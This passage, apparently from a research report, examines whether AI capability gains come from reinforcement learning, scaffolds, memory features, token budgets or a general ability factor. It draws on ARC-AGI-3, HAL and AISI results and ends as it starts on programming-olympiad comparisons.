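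RL can raise Pass@1024 without creating a new ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average has about an 18% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If RL makes success ten times as likely, the chance rises to about 87%, although the model is only doing more often what it could already do. Cheng and colleagues show that reweighting existing strategies can, by itself, widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves. They do not rule out that RL has other effects, because their theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, each of which the base model already has some chance of choosing.

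They also found that 12.7% of the RL version's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because 16 answers are a small sample. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would have been a useful comparison, since some of them would presumably also use strategies missing from the first.

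RL can raise a model's success rate on some problems and lower it on others. One programming task was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Qwen's base version solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After RL on mathematics and some programming, it failed every attempt because all its programs were too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the same RL version succeeded 74 times and the base version never did, though the base version's chance of success on each attempt might have been as high as about 0.3%.

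For practical purposes, an ability that appears once in several thousand attempts is close to no ability at all, so raising it to one in ten is a real gain. The difference between adding and reweighting matters more for predicting what RL could do for a narrow system. Most of these experiments used an RL method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. An attempt with reward R has the advantage

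$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}},$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Success on easier problems can sometimes bring harder ones within reach, but the model needs some successes to start from.

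Broad pretraining supplies those first successes. A Go network would never produce a correct answer to a mathematics problem written in words, so RL would have nothing to reward. We don't know what would happen with a system between these extremes. To find out, someone could pretrain one model on mathematical text alone and another of the same size on broad text, give both the same RL on mathematics, and compare how much each improved at medicine or law. Of these experiments, the comparison of Qwen with Gemma comes closest to that test, but both models had broad pretraining.

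## Experiments that change the tools and scaffold around a fixed model

Experiments on tools and scaffolds leave a model's weights fixed, so any ability that comes from the model was already there. It is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the model and how much from its tools or the people who designed the scaffold.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, has become a common test for such experiments. Players get no instructions, so scoring well requires some competence at tasks they were not prepared for.

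### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

Each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and must discover what these actions do and how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game called FT09, in which small patterned tiles show whether neighbouring tiles should match a reference colour. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. According to ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept only games that at least two out of ten members of the public could finish.

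ARC Prize no longer fully trusted its older grid puzzles as tests of how AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. A team from NVIDIA won its 2025 competition with a score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a 4-billion-parameter model that it trained on synthetic puzzles and trained further during the test. Commercial reasoning models have also made rapid progress, but ARC Prize believes some of it came from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved a puzzle presented as plain numbers, its reasoning used the benchmark's own colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

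ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone can study, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores can mean, it released a program that wins all 25 games by replaying human moves.

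The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a actions, the level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2, \text{ up to a maximum of } 1.15.$$

The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 3 three times as much. A system's score on a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

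For example, a system that matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48%. One that completes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%, so a score of 25% does not mean that a system won a quarter of the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, not thinking, running code or calling tools. This favours scaffolds that help a model work out its moves in advance.

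### Memory between moves

ARC Prize's two scaffolds differ mainly in what they retain from earlier turns. The Standard harness gives the model its earlier moves and any notes it included in its replies, but not its hidden reasoning. It drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning and replaces older turns with a summary (compaction).

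ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both scaffolds on the semi-private games. The table gives its percentage scores at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

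Astra's best scores with the two scaffolds come from different effort settings, but the adapter scored far higher at every setting and cost less. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. When Lehmann and Vahdati consulted the official leaderboard on 13 November 2026, it still listed Astra's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

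The 61.5-point gain in the bottom row of the table is puzzling. If the "none" setting turns off hidden reasoning completely, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, so the gain must have come from compaction or some other difference between the scaffolds. With the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning effort than with a little. Perhaps it wrote more of its thinking into its visible replies, which that scaffold carries forward, but ARC Prize does not report testing this.

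The model seems to have mattered even more than the scaffold. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%. About six months later, Astra reached 62.7% with a similarly minimal scaffold.

OpenAI had already argued in July that poor memory was holding its models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's scaffold, and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. With these changes, Sol also produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. These figures come from the developer and cover the easier games, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make a large effect believable.

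Sol had a record of the keys it had pressed but not of the reasoning and plan behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch before every move.

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when such losses matter. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, was given a fact early in an artificial task and later needed it to choose among 10 options. Luna always succeeded when it had the full history, and also when the scaffold dropped the older turns but let it look the fact up again. When the turns were dropped and it couldn't look the fact up, it succeeded in only 15 of 200 cases, about as often as by guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, succeeded in all 200 cases when it could look the fact up and in none when it couldn't.

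Models are almost certain to fail when they cannot recover the missing fact, so how well they did when they could recover it is more informative. In ARC-AGI-3, however, recovering lost information often uses up an action, such as pressing a key again to see what it does.

Lencevicius also tried to separate the effects of the differences between ARC Prize's two scaffolds by testing Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The table shows the average score with each combination of features.

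| What the scaffold keeps | Invitation to take notes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recent turns only (Standard) | Yes | 9.2 |
| Recent turns and a summary of older ones | Yes | 63.1 |
| Recent turns and a summary of older ones | No | 36.3 |
| Recent turns, a summary and hidden reasoning (Provider Adapter) | No | 71.8 |

Keeping a summary and inviting notes apparently recovered most of the gap, but their exact contributions are very uncertain. Each score comes from one run per game, and two runs of the Standard harness on FT09 scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games on which the two scaffolds were already known to give very different results.

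In all these experiments, the scaffold preserved what the models had worked out while playing, without giving them any information about the rules of the games. This fits Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling well. The scaffold would not have helped a system that had worked out nothing useful.

### Scaffolds built for one game or for many

Other scaffolds contain a strategy, so some of the system's competence may come from the scaffold's designers. In early testing, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of the public games, then tried them on the whole public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with the Duke harness, one of these scaffolds. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

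ARC Prize concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that success with such scaffolds does not carry over to unseen games. The example does not clearly show this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers were working on. If the designers of the Duke harness had not seen TR87, the harness's success on that game is a case of transfer, though a very uneven one. Either way, Opus 4.6 must have been able to read the grids and choose sensible moves, so its score of zero on TR87 understated its ability.

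*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that works across many games. The scaffold has the model write its theory of a game as a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and the chosen action. It checks the program against every move so far and reports any wrong predictions so the model can correct its theory. The model can then use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves without taking any actions in the real game. The scaffold plays this sequence in the real game and stops as soon as the result differs from the program's prediction. In the game LS20, for example, if the program predicted that a key would stay orange but it turned blue, the model would look for the missing rule and revise the program.

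Four configurations of three models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on the public games with ARC Prize's basic scaffold, and between 86.1% and 99.2% with Schema. Much of this gain did not require Schema. The table compares Schema with Claude Code and Codex, commercial coding scaffolds that let a model keep notes and run programs.

| Model | Claude Code or Codex | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 |
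| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 |

Zeng and colleagues then removed or changed parts of Schema and retested Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full version scored 72.9%. Without the step that stops play after a wrong prediction, the score fell to 52.4%, and a version that recorded its theory in prose instead of code scored 58.8%. On one level, where pieces had to fit together without overlapping, the prose version kept returning to the same questions about the rules and took 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the full version.

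Schema also helped outside ARC-AGI-3. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 11 of the 21 public games without Schema and 19 with it. At maximum effort, it won 19 without Schema and all 21 with it, so more reasoning achieved much of what the scaffold did.

These results come from Schema's own designers, who tested it on public games whose rules a program can reproduce. Schema would probably help less with negotiating a contract, since nobody could write an accurate simulator of the other side. It also relies on the model to write and debug the program, so a puzzle network such as the Tiny Recursive Model could not use it.

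A much simpler change, not specific to any game, produced smaller gains. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) told a coding agent to stop and report whenever it ran into difficulty. A short script then reminded it of its goal and let it continue. This raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points across two OpenAI models, each at two effort settings. Scores on a set of labyrinths called AGI Maze also improved in seven of eight comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks and the only test outside games, the changes in score were small and went in both directions, which gives little sign of transfer. The new instruction also increased costs, so extra computation may explain some of the improvement on the games.

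A scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 did better still, although it contained no extra rules or solutions. To find out why, Rodionov had the script restart the game after each defeat instead of leaving restarts to the model. That change alone closed roughly 34 to 60% of the gap. The game's description already included how restarting worked, but the model evidently did not always use this information well.

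Playing seven tutorial labyrinths first did not always help models on a final one. GPT-5.5 scored worse with the tutorials than without them. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from them at extra-high effort, but its results at maximum effort were mixed.

### Less capable models

Results for a small model suggest that a scaffold cannot supply general ability by itself. If it could, it should help weak models at least as much as strong ones. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The model solved 31 of 100 unseen puzzles in a simple loop that let it request examples and try again after a wrong answer, but only 18 inside prime-agent, a scaffold with coding tools.

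The small model probably struggled with the extra task of operating the scaffold. Explicit advice on how to write and check programs helped somewhat, raising its results in the scaffold to between 22 and 33 puzzles. Similarly, the Qwen2.5 models that Chen and colleagues studied did worse with a code interpreter until they were trained to use it.

Lenton and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a system could learn from experience by keeping notes and programs. Each model worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, and each rule came back several times in a new form. The model received a small penalty for every example it requested and every wrong answer. Afterwards, the researchers tested it on new puzzles, some with the same rules and some with new ones.

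Without guidance, Qwen did not measurably reduce its penalties on either test. GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, cut its penalties on the familiar rules by 74% when the researchers told it to write, check and save a program for each one, but its reduction on the new rules was too small to distinguish from chance. The puzzles all use the same basic operations, so reusable building blocks were available in principle, but a program that solved one puzzle did not help with another.

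Without that advice, GLM did much worse even on familiar rules, partly because prime-agent showed it the relevant note on only 40 of 154 occasions. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but the scaffold displayed only six notes at a time and selected them without information about which puzzle came next.

Training Qwen's weights did help with new rules. Lenton and colleagues ran Qwen inside prime-agent, recorded what GLM would have done in the same situations, and trained Qwen to imitate it. Qwen then solved between 47 and 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the scaffold, but the result was still well above the 31 Qwen had solved in the simple loop. However, Qwen learned from a stronger model and only within one puzzle format.

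A weaker model can still gain a lot from a good scaffold. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took a version of VISTA, a human-designed scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, and compared keeping it fixed with letting the model revise the scaffold's memory, tools and other parts while playing each public game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with the fixed scaffold and 77.5% with revisions. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1% to 38.2%. Both scores rose by about 80% in relative terms, but Opus gained twice as many percentage points.

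Terra had scored only 4.6% in Codex, so the specialised scaffold helped it a great deal even before any revisions. On TR87, the revisions raised its score from 11.8% to 100%. However, the model adapted the scaffold to the same game it was scored on, so these gains do not show that the revised scaffold would help with another game.

None of these models was narrow, so the comparisons suggest how scaffold gains depend on a model's strength but cannot show what a scaffold would do for a narrow system.

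### Scaffolds that models write themselves

When people design a scaffold, their own intelligence may account for part of its success. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore had models build scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 without human edits. Each model used a general coding tool to write a scaffold, played five public games with it, and revised the code based on the results. It did this twice. The researchers tested every version on the other 20 public games, which the model had never used for feedback.

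They ran the process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which gave 27 lineages of scaffolds. The table shows the range of the final versions' scores on the 20 held-out games.

| Model and reasoning effort | Final scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 92.6 to 97.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 22.0 to 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.7 to 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 36.4 to 46.8 |
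| Claude Opus 5, high | 2.5 to 26.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 13.8 to 31.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 to 0.8 |

Astra built excellent scaffolds but hardly needed them, since it scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter. The weakest models scored close to zero. Because the same model wrote the scaffold and played the games, a low score could mean that it failed at either task.

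Lehmann and Vahdati swapped some scaffolds between models to separate the ability to write a scaffold from the ability to play with one. Sol's scaffolds did not help Terra or Luna, so the researchers concluded that playing ability limited those models. Sonnet's scaffolds were still nearly useless when Sol played with them, so Sonnet's problem was at least partly in writing them.

The conclusion about Terra is hard to reconcile with the 21.1% it scored when Wang and colleagues tested it with a fixed version of VISTA. Terra could evidently play some of the games with a suitable scaffold. Sol's scaffolds kept only limited notes between calls to the model, and a weaker model may need more support. The two studies also used different procedures, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

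Revising the scaffolds improved scores only slightly on average. Between the first and last versions, scores rose by 8.42 percentage points on the five games that provided feedback but by only 2.80 on the other 20. The 95% interval for the 2.80-point gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have helped on unseen games. Fifteen lineages improved and 12 got worse. One of Sol's scaffolds dropped from 44.0% to 22.0% after revisions that reduced its cost from about $31 to $7 per game.

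The models never chose to keep an earlier version unchanged, although the instructions allowed it. If Lehmann and Vahdati had always picked the version with the best score on the five feedback games, the average gain on the other 20 would have been 4.53 points, with an interval above zero. They thought of this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs an independent test.

Wang and colleagues found even less transfer on Terminal-Bench. They used an automatic procedure to revise a scaffold on 45 tasks and select the best version on 10 more, then tested that version on 34 others. Three models averaged 63.2% on those 34 tasks with both the original scaffold and the revised one. Revised scaffolds did score higher on the tasks used to revise them, but simply sampling several solutions and checking them with the same tests worked better.

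People have done better than models at designing scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, at least on the public games. Tycho, a system that people helped to develop, scored 100% on all of them with Opus 5 at extra-high effort. On 20 of those games, the final scaffolds that Opus 5 wrote for itself averaged 39.95%. Some of the difference may be because Tycho is fitted to the public games, since its designers used the whole public set to choose between versions.

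### Which scaffold makes a fair test

ARC Prize favours a minimal scaffold mainly because designers might put their own intelligence into a more elaborate one. A designer can raise a system's score on ARC-AGI-3 by choosing the tools and writing detailed instructions, without making the system better at anything else. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should not need people to prepare it for each new type of task. ARC Prize keeps a separate community leaderboard for specialised scaffolds, where entrants report their own scores and ARC Prize does not normally verify them.

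OpenAI replied that a generic scaffold is not neutral. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and to work from summaries in long conversations, and ChatGPT and Codex use both features. If a test removes these features, a low score may reflect the setup rather than the model. OpenAI therefore recommends testing models with the settings that customers use.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is a good one for these two features. Neither contains any strategy for the games, so ARC Prize's concern about human guidance does not apply to them. The argument would not extend to a scaffold like Tycho, which people developed specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Schema is in between, because it contains no rules of particular games but prescribes how to discover them.

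A minimal scaffold is still useful because it lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions. If each company supplies its own memory features, a difference in scores could come from those features or from the models. After testing Astra, ARC Prize decided to publish results from both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses.

ARC Prize also expects the boundary between model and scaffold to keep moving. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason this way without being prompted to. If developers likewise train models to use the best general ideas from today's scaffolds, a future model may pass with the Standard harness by doing what a scaffold does now.

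## Statistical estimates across many models

Studies of tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning mostly report gains on their own benchmarks, so the gains are hard to compare. A 15-point gain on a logic puzzle may be a larger or smaller improvement than a 15-point gain on a science test. Some researchers have therefore converted gains into a common unit, and others have pooled scores from many models.

### Compute-equivalent gain

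Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured additions in units of training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an addition, and a model without the addition would need compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

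For example, if a benchmark score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, an addition worth 7 points has a CEG of 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 5. If the score rose by only 5 points per tenfold increase, the same 7 points would give a CEG of 10<sup>1.4</sup>, or about 25. A high CEG can therefore mean that the addition is powerful or that more training compute has little effect on the benchmark score.

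Davidson and colleagues reviewed additions from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and better fine-tuning data. Most had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the study, described the best results as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. That cost covers only the extra training, and some of the methods also made the model around 100 times more expensive to run.

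The researchers ran no experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds taken from other people's results. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translation system. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it could use a translation system.

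Davidson and colleagues warn that such gains are often specific to one domain, while extra training compute tends to help more widely. Giving a model a calculator might raise its arithmetic score as much as training it with five times the compute, but only the extra compute is likely to improve its summaries too. Two additions with the same CEG on one benchmark can therefore differ greatly in how much they improve a model's generality.

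Some scaffolds have no CEG because the bare model could not attempt the task. One let a language model play Minecraft, and another let GPT-4 run chemistry equipment. These look like the clearest cases of an addition creating an ability, though the Minecraft scaffold relied on the model writing code, which language models could already do. CEG is also undefined for a narrow system outside its domain. For example, no amount of extra training on Go would teach a Go network French, so there is no C′ to compare with.

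Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same measure to the training that teaches models to reason at length before answering. On the science test GPQA, OpenAI's o1 did as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about 9 times more pretraining compute. Two mathematics tests gave similar estimates. Reasoning training helped more broadly than most earlier additions, with reasoning models outperforming their counterparts on about 90% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. But most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on such tasks. Epoch AI also had to guess which earlier model each reasoning model came from.

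### Models and scaffolds on a shared leaderboard

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech, estimates how much of the variation in scores across many AI agents comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. It uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of agents on benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and science. The data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. For most benchmarks, HAL has results from a general scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code, and from a specialist scaffold designed for that benchmark.

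Gundlach and colleagues first converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. A rise from 94% to 95% adds 0.19 to the logit, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04. They then predicted the logit from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which together accounted for about 52% of the variation. To this they added either a term for each model or a term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms improved the prediction more, so they concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do.

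That claim is narrower than it sounds. The models were all at or near the frontier at release, and adding GPT-2 to the sample would have made the choice of model matter far more. Better models also tend to cost more, so holding cost constant removes part of their advantage. Because most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, a scaffold's term can fit the peculiarities of that benchmark, whereas each model has a single term across all benchmarks.

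In the most extreme comparisons, a specialist scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, it helped some models and hurt others. When the scaffold changed, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order on GAIA, not much above the 50% expected by chance. Rankings on some other benchmarks were more stable.

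Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis a first pass. Their results depend on using HAL's general scaffold as the baseline, and every scaffold would look better if compared with a model without tools. They could not separate the effects of memory, tools and prompts. They also had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, carry out and review the data analysis under their guidance. Since Claude models in Anthropic's scaffold were among the best performers, an independent check would be useful.

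Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the specialist scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks. HAL mostly tests each one only on the benchmark it was designed for, so the data provide little evidence about transfer. A scaffold that makes a model much better at reproducing scientific results might not improve its web browsing.

### Scaffolds and larger token budgets

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how much scaffolds help over time. It compares the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold from outside developers, using the software tasks of SWE-bench. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and it later narrowed. It may have narrowed because stronger models need less help, but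 AISI points out that the benchmark may have become too easy, or that scaffold developers may not have caught up with the newest models.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), also at AISI, kept the scaffold fixed and gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual. A token budget limits how much text a model can process before it has to stop. The scaffold summarised older turns when the record grew too long, and the models could submit up to 999 answers to each task. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own scale.

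| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

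The two programming benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports a gain of about 25% on them when the budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

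The scoring was generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also told the model whether each submission was right. In that version, submissions after the first added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 when the model had to judge for itself. People asking a question usually can't supply that feedback, so the smaller figure is closer to ordinary use.

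Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets. They solved harder tasks and did so more consistently, while the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets on FrontierMath. AISI found the same pattern in cybersecurity, where it estimates how long the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time would take a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 for the newest models and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent one, which are similar increases of about seven and six times. Over the past year, however, progress looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, so newer models also tended to gain more in proportion.

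Extra tokens cannot make up for every missing ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early in a 32-step simulated cyberattack, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving but eventually slowed, and past a certain point they would have gained more by spending additional tokens on fresh, independent attempts.

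Within limits, more computation at the time of use can make up for less training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from a test of reasoning over long documents, where models with about a tenth of the training compute needed roughly ten times as many tokens to reach the same score. Jones found a similar trade-off for the board game Hex. A Hex network can only play Hex, so a system can benefit from more computation when it runs without being general.

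### The general factor in benchmark scores

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

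The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the statistical method, which gives each AI model one number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how quickly scores on it rise to the maximum. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

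The evidence for a general factor is that the index's single number predicts a model's scores on the separate benchmarks well. The existence of the index is not itself evidence, because the method assumes that one number is enough. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* instead tests for a general factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation, and the benchmarks that counted most towards it all had positive weights. The second component captured much less. Models that scored highly on it were good at operating computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

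Other researchers have found an even stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, attributed 66% of the variation to it, compared with 40 to 50% in typical studies of human intelligence. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests were more alike than the tests usually given to people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75%, using 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and also warns that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

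The general factor may be weakening as developers specialise their models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The evidence is thin because the later group has only four models. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the largest would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

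### Correlation and transfer

A strong general factor does not show that improving one skill improves the rest. Suppose a developer releases three models in a row, which score 20, 50 and 80 on both mathematics and programming. The scores in the two subjects correlate perfectly, but they would do so even if the developer had bought separate training data for each subject every time and neither subject's data had improved scores in the other.

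Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

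Release date is a large part of the problem. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks that include both will produce similar rankings whatever they measure. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that, among frontier models, training compute explained little once the analysis allowed for release date. Release date is a proxy for everything developers improved over time, including their data, training methods and choice of training tasks.

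The samples also consist almost entirely of broadly trained models. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can give a low score to a highly specialised model that is excellent in its own domain. If the samples included networks for chess, Go and Sudoku, along with tests of those games, each network would lead in its own game and fail at everything else, and the correlations would fall. The general factor therefore describes the models that developers now choose to build, not a fixed relation between skills, and it cannot predict what would happen if someone made a Go network better at Go.

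Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. A strong correlation would be evidence that broadly trained models share an ability that extends beyond the tasks their developers targeted, but it would not show that training on one subject produces that ability.

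That requires changing one skill and watching the others, as the fine-tuning experiments did. After the same mathematics training, Cheng and colleagues' two models often had scores that moved in opposite directions on other benchmarks. If a single ability determined all the scores and mathematics training raised it, both models should have improved on every benchmark. Epoch AI expects that, in a contingent world, AI systems will keep improving in general only as long as developers can afford to work on each ability.

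## Comparisons of specialised and general systems on the same tasks

If a single underlying ability governs most tasks, general systems should eventually outperform specialised ones at their specialties, with little task-specific preparation. If abilities are mostly separate, specialised systems should keep their advantage. Comparisons in programming, mathematics, medicine and science offer some evidence, but few of the specialised systems were narrow, because developers had adapted most of them from broadly trained models.

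Winning at a specialist's task is a sign of generality only if the same model, with the same weights, also does well at unrelated tasks, since a program built for that one task could win too. A doctor who loses to a chess program can still do far more kinds of work than the program can, so a loss is not a sign of narrowness.

### Programming: o1-ioi and o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024 it had six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks so that contestants could earn partial credit. Contestants had ten hours and could submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counted.

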